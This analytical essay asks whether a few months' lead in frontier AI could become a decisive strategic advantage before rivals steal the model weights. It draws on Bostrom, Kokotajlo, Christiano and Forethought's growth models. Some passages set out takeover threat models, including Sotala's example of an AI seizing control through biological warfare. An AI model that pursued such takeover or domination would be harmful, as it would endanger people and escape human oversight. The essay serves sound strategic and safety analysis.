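# Could a short lead in frontier AI become decisive before the model is stolen?

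## How theft could limit an AI lead, and what would make a lead decisive

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI models of their day. The strongest of these companies are in the United States, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Some politicians and company leaders describe this as a race and argue that the winner could gain lasting power over everyone else. Theft could prevent that, because a trained model is a very large file, and a rival that copies the file can have the model too. So a short lead becomes decisive only if the leader can use it to gain an irreversible advantage before a rival steals the model or builds an equal one.

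### Weights, compute and the theft lag

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model.

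Training is the expensive part of building a model, and a thief who steals the weights pays only to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. By an estimate it uses, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). According to RAND, someone who has the weights only needs enough compute to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible loss from such a theft at years of technological advantage.

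In this section, the leader is the state or company with the most capable model, and the follower is its nearest rival. The theft lag is the time from when the leader has a model to when a rival can run a stolen copy of it. In that time, the rival has to obtain the weights, whether by hacking a data centre or recruiting an employee. It also has to find the chips, reconstruct the architecture and set up the software. A rival that has prepared may have the model running within days of obtaining the weights, while one without enough chips may take much longer.

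The theft lag leaves out the time a rival needs to put the stolen model to use, which depends on what the rival wants. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. In his example, the model speeds research up fivefold, and a thief could get the same speedup in its own laboratories. But he thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture about how the leader built the model. A later RAND report counts that missing know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights, among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. A thief without it can run the stolen model and still struggle to train a successor. Banerjee adds, however, that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

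### What "decisive" means

The standard term for a decisive lead is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom separately asks whether a project with this advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world.

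The bar for a decisive lead is very high, and it depends on the competition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference page on the EA Forum, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require far more than the ability to destroy, since the dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

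*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor with superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) to gain overwhelming superiority. The description includes at least three advantages, and theft threatens each differently.

The power to disarm a rival is the ability to neutralise its defences cheaply and at little risk to oneself. This falls short of Bostrom's definition, because a leader could disarm one country without ruling all of them. The leader needs this power only long enough to use it, so a theft the month after it acts would come too late. Disarming a nuclear power, though, means overcoming its ability to retaliate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that this might take a very substantial lead in AI.

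Lasting military superiority is an even weaker standard for a decisive lead. The leader would win most wars it fought, but the rival would survive and might keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The leader would have to stay ahead for years, which would give a thief years to steal the models used to develop the new weapons, though the thief would still have to build the weapons.

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, whoever has the better systems also improves them faster, so even a small lead keeps growing and competitors can never close it. This is an advantage in AI itself, and alone it gives the leader no power over anyone. It is also the advantage most directly exposed to theft, because a rival that steals the system doing the research gets the means to make further progress as well as the leader's current results. Whether the rival can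 then do research with it as fast as the leader depends largely on access to chips.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala proposes a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He needed the term to study dangerous AI systems, which could kill hundreds of millions of people without ever ruling the survivors. The threshold is too low to be useful for studying rivalry between states, because the large nuclear powers arguably meet it already. More usefully, his earlier essay observes that the advantage an actor needs depends on what it wants to keep. An AI that cared nothing for human lives could use cruder methods than one that had to spare them, and any attacker must be able to rebuild or live without whatever it destroys. Sotala is writing about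 an AI that acts on its own account, but the point also applies to governments. A government that wants to disarm a rival without mass death and keep trading with the rest of the world afterwards probably needs a larger lead and more time than one that does not care about either.

The answer therefore depends on what "decisive" means. Six months might be enough for a growing lead in AI research but far too little to disarm a nuclear state. Grace also notes that copies of a single AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because the copies might answer to different owners. A successful theft divides control of the copies in this way.

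### The basic condition

Conversion time is how long a leader needs, from the day it has the model, to turn a new AI capability into an advantage that its rival can no longer reverse. The theft cap is the limit that expected theft puts on the lead, and it binds when conversion time is longer than the theft lag.

Theft is not the only way to lose a lead, however. The rival also has researchers, and it may reach the level of the leader's model without ever touching the weights. The leader's usable window is therefore whichever is shorter, the theft lag or the time the rival needs to catch up independently. With *C* for conversion time, *T* for the theft lag and *R* for independent catch-up, the leader succeeds only if

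*C* < min(*T*, *R*).

When *R* is smaller than *T*, better security does not lengthen the lead, because the rival catches up through its own work before the model is stolen. A frightened rival may also shorten the lead in other ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that face permanent subordination to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres.

Nobody knows *T* in advance, and using its average can mislead. Suppose the theft is equally likely to happen after two months or after ten, so the expected theft lag is six months. Judged by that average, a leader that needs five months to convert its lead would succeed and one that needs nine would fail. In fact, each has a 50% chance of finishing before the theft, although the slower leader succeeds only if the rival does not catch up by itself first. A leader's prospects depend on the probability that the theft comes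 after the conversion, which cannot be determined from the average lag alone.

### Three measures of a lead

People usually state an AI lead in months, which can mean more than one thing. Suppose the leader is at 130 on a scale of AI capability and the follower is at 100, so the capability gap is 30 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, say six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. If the follower gains 3 points a month, that is ten months. If it could gain 10 points a month by copying published methods, the catch-up time would fall to three months, while the gap and the calendar lag would stay the same. And if the leader had covered its last 30 points in two months, the calendar lag would be two months, but the gap would still be 30 points.

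Published estimates usually give the calendar lag, because it is the easiest of the three to measure. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that China's best models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. It predicts that China will match any given American model about six months after it appears. That follows only if Chinese developers make the same progress as fast as the Americans did, which may be true today but could change. *AI Security Priorities* claims that theft could erase years of advantage. Theft cannot remove years from a calendar lag of half a year, but it could save the thief years of work if the thief would have needed that long to get there alone.

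Catch-up time is the relevant measure for the leader's window, because the rival is trying to match the model the leader had at the start, which is a fixed target.

### Three timelines

Suppose the theft lag is six months and the rival can put the stolen model to use the day it starts running. In the first two cases, the rival would need eighteen months to catch up through its own work.

If conversion takes three months, the leader finishes three months before the theft. The rival may still gain a good deal commercially and scientifically from the stolen model, but the theft can no longer undo the leader's advantage. Even a theft lag of four months would leave the leader enough time.

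If conversion takes twelve months, the rival has the model when the leader is only halfway through, so theft caps the lead. The leader could avoid this by delaying the theft at least another six months, or by cutting its conversion time to less than six months. A security improvement that delayed the theft by only a month or two would not change the outcome.

In the last case, the rival catches up unaided in four months, so the theft two months later doesn't change how long the leader has. A leader that needs three months still succeeds, but one that needs five fails, even though it would have finished before the theft. Evidence that theft takes a long time is therefore not enough to show that a lead is safe.

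### What the evidence has to settle

These timelines assume their numbers. In reality each number depends on facts about AI and about the rival, and the following five matter most.

- **Speed of progress.** If AI improves slowly, the leader gains little new capability before the theft. If it improves very fast, a copy that is six months old may be far inferior to what the leader has by then. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips.

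- **Rate of leakage.** Diffusion is everything the follower gains from the leader's work, by whatever route: publications, hiring, theft, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and so copying some of its ability without access to its weights. Theft shortens *T*, while the other routes mostly shorten *R*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a huge lead is unlikely as long as states can steal models at will, and they report a general belief that AI companies reach only the second or third of five security levels.

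- **The thief's compute.** Running one copy of a stolen model is cheap, but running a national research programme on it is not. 80,000 Hours puts American AI compute at roughly sixteen times China's. If both countries gave the same share of their chips to the same model, the United States could run about sixteen copies for every Chinese one. Possession of the weights would then be equal and the work done with them very unequal.

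- **The kind of advantage.** A threshold advantage comes from reaching a given level of capability, even if a rival is close behind. A gap advantage depends on how far behind the rival is. The basic condition treats the window as closed once the rival has the stolen model, and this may be too pessimistic for the leader where the gap is what counts. By then the leader may have a better model, and the thief holds a copy of the old one.

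- **The time needed to act.** Conversion includes whatever has to happen outside the computer: designing and building weapons, testing them, training people to use them, and obtaining a political decision to threaten or to strike. An AI that does ten years of research in a month does not make a factory ten years' worth of missiles in the same month. A leader whose research takes weeks could still face a conversion time of years.

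## The argument that faster progress makes a shorter lead decisive

A six-month lead in shipbuilding or artillery never let one country conquer the rest, but some writers think a future six-month lead in AI could, because AI may speed up research so much that a few months bring as much technical change as decades used to. The writer who argued this most fully later found a serious mistake in his reasoning, though parts of the argument still hold.

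### One winner or several

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the number of winners depends on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. To estimate how far apart real projects tend to be, he looks at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and crewed spaceflight. The second superpower achieved each one between one month and five years after the first. A lead of that size would be longer than a takeoff of days or weeks, but would matter little in one that took decades.

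If takeoff lasts about a year, a short lead may or may not be decisive. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower reaches the self-improvement stage only in month 15. The follower stays six months behind throughout, but the capability gap becomes enormous near the end, and Bostrom thinks the leader could use that advantage to disable its competitors permanently. Without theft, the follower would have to wait until month 18 for superintelligence. Stealing a copy of the leader's system in month 13 would remove most of that wait.

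Bostrom expects imitation to get harder as the gap widens. A follower that is too far behind may not understand the leader's advances, and an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. These points apply better to ideas than to model weights, because a thief can run stolen weights without understanding how they work.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already bring almost as much growth and military capability. By "slow" he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, which would still be far faster than any growth on record. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page of notes on the debate, tentatively interprets him as saying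 that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could fight back with some effect. He still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview of a later round of the dispute.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's picture for the sake of argument. He assumes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects. Even then, he gives at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could take over the world if it chose to. His reasoning has five steps.

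1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (just under four months) should give the same superiority.
3. Leaks and spying will not speed up by the same factor, because they depend on human beings and their institutions.
4. The leading project can keep its inventions to itself for several years without going bankrupt. When Kokotajlo wrote, the AI company DeepMind was costing its parent about a billion dollars a year.
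5. A project that keeps its inventions secret will pull further ahead of its rivals, even if the rest of the world combined invents more.

The last step comes from a toy model. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard plus everything public, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with. The other projects combined may know more, but no single rival does, because they also hide discoveries from each other. If more ideas mean faster research, the leader's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

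Kokotajlo illustrates the argument with a leader whose advantage shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff. He equates this with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but multiplying six months by 10 and by 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months equals thirty years of industrial-era progress only if progress is at least sixty times faster. At the lower end of Christiano's range, a six-month lead falls far short of the thirty years the first step requires, even if every other step is right.

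### Would thirty years have been enough?

Kokotajlo compares countries across time using the Elo ratings that rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War as a later example, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war.

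One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel. The reader argued that Germany lacked the stocks to finish conquering western Europe, and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied fuel and steel in the amounts and quality its forces needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have won before its economy collapsed, or would have reorganised its industry within a year or two, but when pressed he conceded that he might be wrong. The reader also mentioned the American war in Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat even though the enemy's serious weapons mostly dated from before 1989.

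The fuel objection applies to AI too, since factories still have to build whatever weapons a model designs. Winning battles is also easier than ruling afterwards, and the Gulf War was fought against one country, so neither it nor the old warships show that a thirty-year lead would have let a country control the world. Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for doubt, and most of Kokotajlo's examples predate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an exchange posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. A country that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons does not need to match its rival's technology to avoid being dominated.

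The second step, which shrinks thirty years to three years or to a few months, assumes that everything relevant to conquest speeds up together. If research ran 100 times faster but weapons production only 5 times faster, four months would yield 33 years' worth of new designs but less than two years' worth of new weapons. Kokotajlo himself later called the proportional scaling a plausible conjecture, and said he would like data showing that the lead needed for conquest had fallen as the output of ideas rose.

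### Do secrets keep for longer?

Step three of the argument bears most directly on theft. Suppose spies manage one major theft every two years on average, and that this rate stays constant however fast technology advances. Over a thirty-year lead in the industrial era, they would succeed about fifteen times. If progress is 100 times faster, the top of Christiano's range, the same lead lasts under four months, and the chance of even one theft in that time is about one in seven. If progress is only ten times faster, the bottom of his range, the lead lasts three years, and the chance of at least one theft is nearly four in five.

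The comparison with the industrial era also makes the lead look safer than it is in one respect. Trade secrets used to leak piece by piece, through emigrating craftsmen and copied blueprints, while a single theft of weights transfers a finished model. The rate of theft could also change. Kokotajlo admitted that AI could make spying easier or harder and that he was not confident about it.

But stolen knowledge takes time to use. Another reader remarked that thirty years was long enough to understand and reproduce a stolen machine, while a few months might be too short to learn to use stolen source code as skilfully as the team that wrote it. Others expected this learning to speed up too, because AI would do much of the testing.

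Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025 while discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a Forethought article by the researcher Tom Davidson. He argued that if a country with AI progresses 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers will still need about as long as before to take apart its products and copy them. Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copyist starts with clues. Kokotajlo, unlike Davidson, was assuming that the follower had no comparable AI and that its engineers worked at human speed. He agreed that a follower with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times faster. If the follower's AI was six months behind, he expected a speedup somewhere in between, and thought that whatever it copied would probably be obsolete by the time it finished.

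A thief with the leader's current weights would have almost the same AI that Davidson was imagining. But Kokotajlo expects such thefts to become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know the important secrets and a less advanced attacker will struggle to break into a more advanced company's computers. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking will decline, but he thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion and that sales and publications matter more.

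### The mistake

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), published in January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument. He still believed its first two steps, but he had made a mistake in explaining how a project would keep its lead. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas when arguing that it would grow, but in years when arguing that it would be large enough to be decisive.

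He explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project relies entirely on its own research, the leader's accumulated research grows relative to its rival's, while its lead in time stays fixed.

In reality, projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public sources. In the car example, most of the acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot because both are soon moving much faster.

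As an invented example, suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year and the leader discovers another 10, which it hides. The follower has only the public ideas. If the leader has 270 hidden ideas, the follower needs three years to gain as many, so the lead is three years. If everything then speeds up tenfold, the world publishes 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 hidden ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader now adds 100 hidden ideas a year, so after a year it has 370, but its lead is only about five months. Getting back to three years would take 2,700 hidden ideas, which the leader would need about 24 years to reach at this rate.

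The required lead is 2,700 ideas at either pace, which takes thirty years at the old pace and three at the new one. The second step therefore shortens the required lead in years without making conquest any easier. According to Kokotajlo, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is then almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

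The source of the acceleration is therefore crucial. 80,000 Hours reports that American models lead Chinese ones by about six and a half months. If progress became ten times faster almost entirely because of public research and tools available to both countries, that lead would fall to about three weeks. If each country depended on its own AI and China followed the same path at the same pace, the lead would stay at six and a half months and be worth more than five years of progress at today's speed. Theft differs from both cases because it immediately moves the trailing country to where the leader was when the thief copied the file.

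### What survives the retraction

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible, and that it would probably be enough for 30% of the strategically relevant research to happen inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He doesn't derive this figure, but the invented numbers can show why the share matters. If the leader makes 30 discoveries a year and the world publishes 70, a three-year lead is 210 ideas. After the tenfold speed-up, rebuilding that three-year lead takes a little over six years instead of 24. A larger hoard would also speed up the leader's research, which would shorten this further. But his claim is about a takeoff that lasts years, so it is of little use to a leader who expects a theft in six months.

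Countries are also better placed than companies to make a short lead decisive. In the discussion of the 2019 essay, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same, because a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less, and in a rapidly growing economy it soon has less money for compute than competitors that do sell. Rich investors could support it for a while, but after three years they might be poor compared with everyone who had shared in the boom. This weakens Kokotajlo's fourth step, because DeepMind could afford its losses in an economy growing at a normal rate.

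Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Both replies seem sound, although selling access exposes a model to distillation. Kokotajlo also thinks a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion instead of fighting it, which would make the distinction between companies and governments less important.

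Finally, a commenter on the retraction argued that technology might speed up abruptly while social processes such as spying and defection lagged behind, which would make hoarding easier than in any earlier period of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in clock time. He said only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

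### Could the followers combine?

The other projects could pool their research and shut the leader out. In 2019, Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to form than a trade bloc, because AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. If it did succeed, he argued, the coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. He later added that a large group would leak more than a single company, so the leader could spy on the coalition more easily than it could spy on the leader. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength, since the second- to tenth-strongest states rarely unite against the strongest.

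The second reply is true but does not help the original leader, who loses either way. The first depends on what limits AI progress. If compute and money matter more than conversations between rare individuals, as Christiano thought, a coalition can form through ordinary trade. Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines used to make advanced chips. If the second-best AI developer is only six months behind, ASML can refuse the leader's terms and wait for the other developer. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI would get around this, perhaps by buying ASML or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expects that going to the suppliers would take many months, which a leader worried about theft may not have.

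A coalition can also help the leader. Davidson notes that the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and more than half together with its allies. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Adding partners to that effort also gives thieves more places to try to steal the technology.

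### A narrow lead in one field

The arguments above concern a general lead in technology, but Sotala argues that an AI may only need to be better at some form of attack than everyone else is at defending against it. In his example, an AI with moderate skill in logistics and production gains an advantage in biological warfare that human defences cannot match. It could then take over without a fast takeoff and without being vastly more intelligent than people in every field.

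His main reason is that attack may be easier than defence. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology sooner and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Schneier adds that society has mostly won so far because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy it. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it covers criminals and terrorists with human abilities.

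Governments are less free to use some of these weapons than the AI in the example. Sotala observes that countries avoid engineered pandemics partly because the disease could spread back to their own people, a danger an AI without a body might not face. A state therefore needs an attack it can aim, such as one on a rival's computers or missile launchers.

If one crucial ability is enough, the thirty-year standard no longer applies, and a lead of weeks might be decisive if the weapon is ready to use. But the leader would have to act quickly, because a thief who copied the model would gain the same ability to attack, and by Sotala's own reasoning the leader would then struggle to defend itself. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested AI for nuclear targeting as one such ability. Many companies could build it, but only a state with a large nuclear arsenal could use it. A stolen copy would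 be harmless in the hands of most countries, but the rivals that a nuclear leader fears most already have the weapons to use it.

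## Growth models: how much progress could fit into a few months

At today's pace of research, a leader that expects a theft in six months would make six months of AI progress before it happened. Arguments that a short lead could be decisive assume that research will by then run 10 or 100 times faster. Economists have standard models of how research builds on its own results, and several groups have applied them to AI to estimate the possible speed-up. Their estimates depend heavily on how fast research is moving when AI takes it over, which is one of the things the groups know least about.

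### The software feedback loop

AI progress comes from more compute and from better software, which here means training algorithms, data, and the programs that surround a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks what would happen if AI systems did all the software research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

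The parameter *r* measures which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the effort spent so far, doubles once. If *r* is 2, each software doubling takes 41% more effort than the one before. There are now twice as many AI researchers to supply that effort, so the doubling takes only 71% as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much effort as the last, and even twice as many researchers need 35% longer. In general, each doubling takes

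2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before it. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

### Six months on fixed chips

The table applies this formula to a six-month window, for two different starting speeds.

| *r* | Doublings if the first takes three months | Doublings if the first takes one month |
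|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | unlimited after 3.4 months |

From the slow start, software becomes three to six times as efficient, whatever the value of *r*. From the fast start, even slowing progress (*r* = 0.7) achieves more in six months than the strongest acceleration does from the slow start. The "unlimited" entry arises because each doubling takes less time than the last (one month, then 0.71, then 0.5, and so on), so infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 months, although real software would reach some limit first.

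The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, which is too optimistic. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and have to share chips for their experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*, with a median estimate of 0.3. At that value, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. From the one-month start, the three values of *r* then give about 5, 6.6 and 8.6 doublings. From the three-month start, they all give about 2.

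Starting speed therefore matters far more than *r* in a short window. A leader with six months before a theft needs a large jump in research speed as soon as AI takes over the work, because acceleration that builds over two years would come too late.

### Forethought's forecast

To estimate that jump, Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but no more chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

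Forethought estimates that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, rather than 900 times faster. Five AI researchers in a survey expected overall AI progress to speed up between 2 and 20 times, and their average answer implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When they were asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

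For *r*, Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, based mainly on how quickly image-recognition software improved as the number of researchers grew. The other major parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought guesses that training the AI that does the research would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. It then estimates how much better than the brain a learning system could be, given better data and no biological constraints. Together, these estimates imply that training could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

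Forethought ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges. It puts the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and within four months at about 40%. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and about 10% within four months.

Roughly three years separate GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, from ChatGPT. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so with compute fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Software research would have to run at six times its recent speed to fit that into one year, and at eighteen times to fit it into four months. If it held steady at the median starting speed of eight times its recent speed, six months would bring two years of AI progress.

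The 40% figure is the chance of three years' progress in any four-month period of the simulation, however long after the start. The chance of such a burst in the first four months, or before an early theft, is lower. However, the chip stock would probably keep growing in reality, which would add to the progress. In another version of Forethought's simulation, where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress within one year rises to 32%, mostly because this version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

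### How much of this is guesswork?

The forecast is less solid than it looks because its estimate of *r* is only slightly above the dividing line of 1, and several of the adjustments behind that estimate are large enough to move it below that line. Forethought starts at 1.4, the figure for image recognition. It doubles this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, then raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute is fixed, to 1.7 because there would no longer be ever larger machines on which to discover new methods, and to 1.2 to allow for ideas running out.

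The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Forethought suggests that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient, but gives no reason why the upper figure could not be 3,000 or 3 million. If the true ceiling is much higher, the model understates the chance of an extreme explosion. Running thousands of simulations cannot correct this, because they all draw from the ranges the researchers chose.

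Forethought acknowledges most of this. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trusts its results to one significant figure at most. The mathematics is still useful, since anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the results change. But the percentages mainly express the judgement of a few informed people and should carry about as much weight as that judgement would without a simulation.

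Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a more recent estimate and criticizes the usual models for treating enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A self-sustaining explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without new capabilities, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and without greater efficiency, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

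Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the returns on capability and 1.07 for the returns on efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they do in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The efficiency estimate corresponds most closely to *r*, and it is lower than most earlier central estimates, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, partly because they measure different things. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs together.

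In his model, the starting speed also depends heavily on the tasks that AI still cannot do. Under his central assumption about how easily one research task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour could make research at most about 6 times as productive if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. A leader whose AI can do most but not all AI research may therefore progress much more slowly than one whose AI can do all of it.

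### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Tadepalli leaves out the most common objection to a software explosion, which is that ideas have to be tested. Testing a promising algorithm may require a large experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra research labour can keep compensating for missing compute, for example by designing smaller and better experiments. If it is below 1, the compute shortage eventually caps research. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and labour then grows 900-fold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, which Forethought assumes, research effort increases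 30 times, before any loss from duplicated work. With an elasticity of 0.8, it increases about 8 times, and with 0.5 it only doubles. The elasticity therefore affects the starting speed, which matters most in a six-month window.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They used data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough for AI labour to replace a great deal of compute.

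But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. Adding researchers would then not help without more large experiments. An explosion could still happen if each improvement made the next one easier to find, but they consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

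The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, which means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio varied. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3. The error in the assumed ratio would do little harm if it were the same for every company and year, but nobody has shown that it is.

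Forethought responds to the objection that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works for small experiments, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it may not work for the largest ones, because the same algorithms also improve the leading models, and testing an idea at full scale still takes as many chips as before. Forethought replies that software has kept improving in recent years even though the number of full-scale experiments has not grown much. That is good evidence that progress can continue with a fixed number of large experiments, but much weaker evidence that 900 times as much labour could speed it up eightfold, because the companies have never had close to that much labour.

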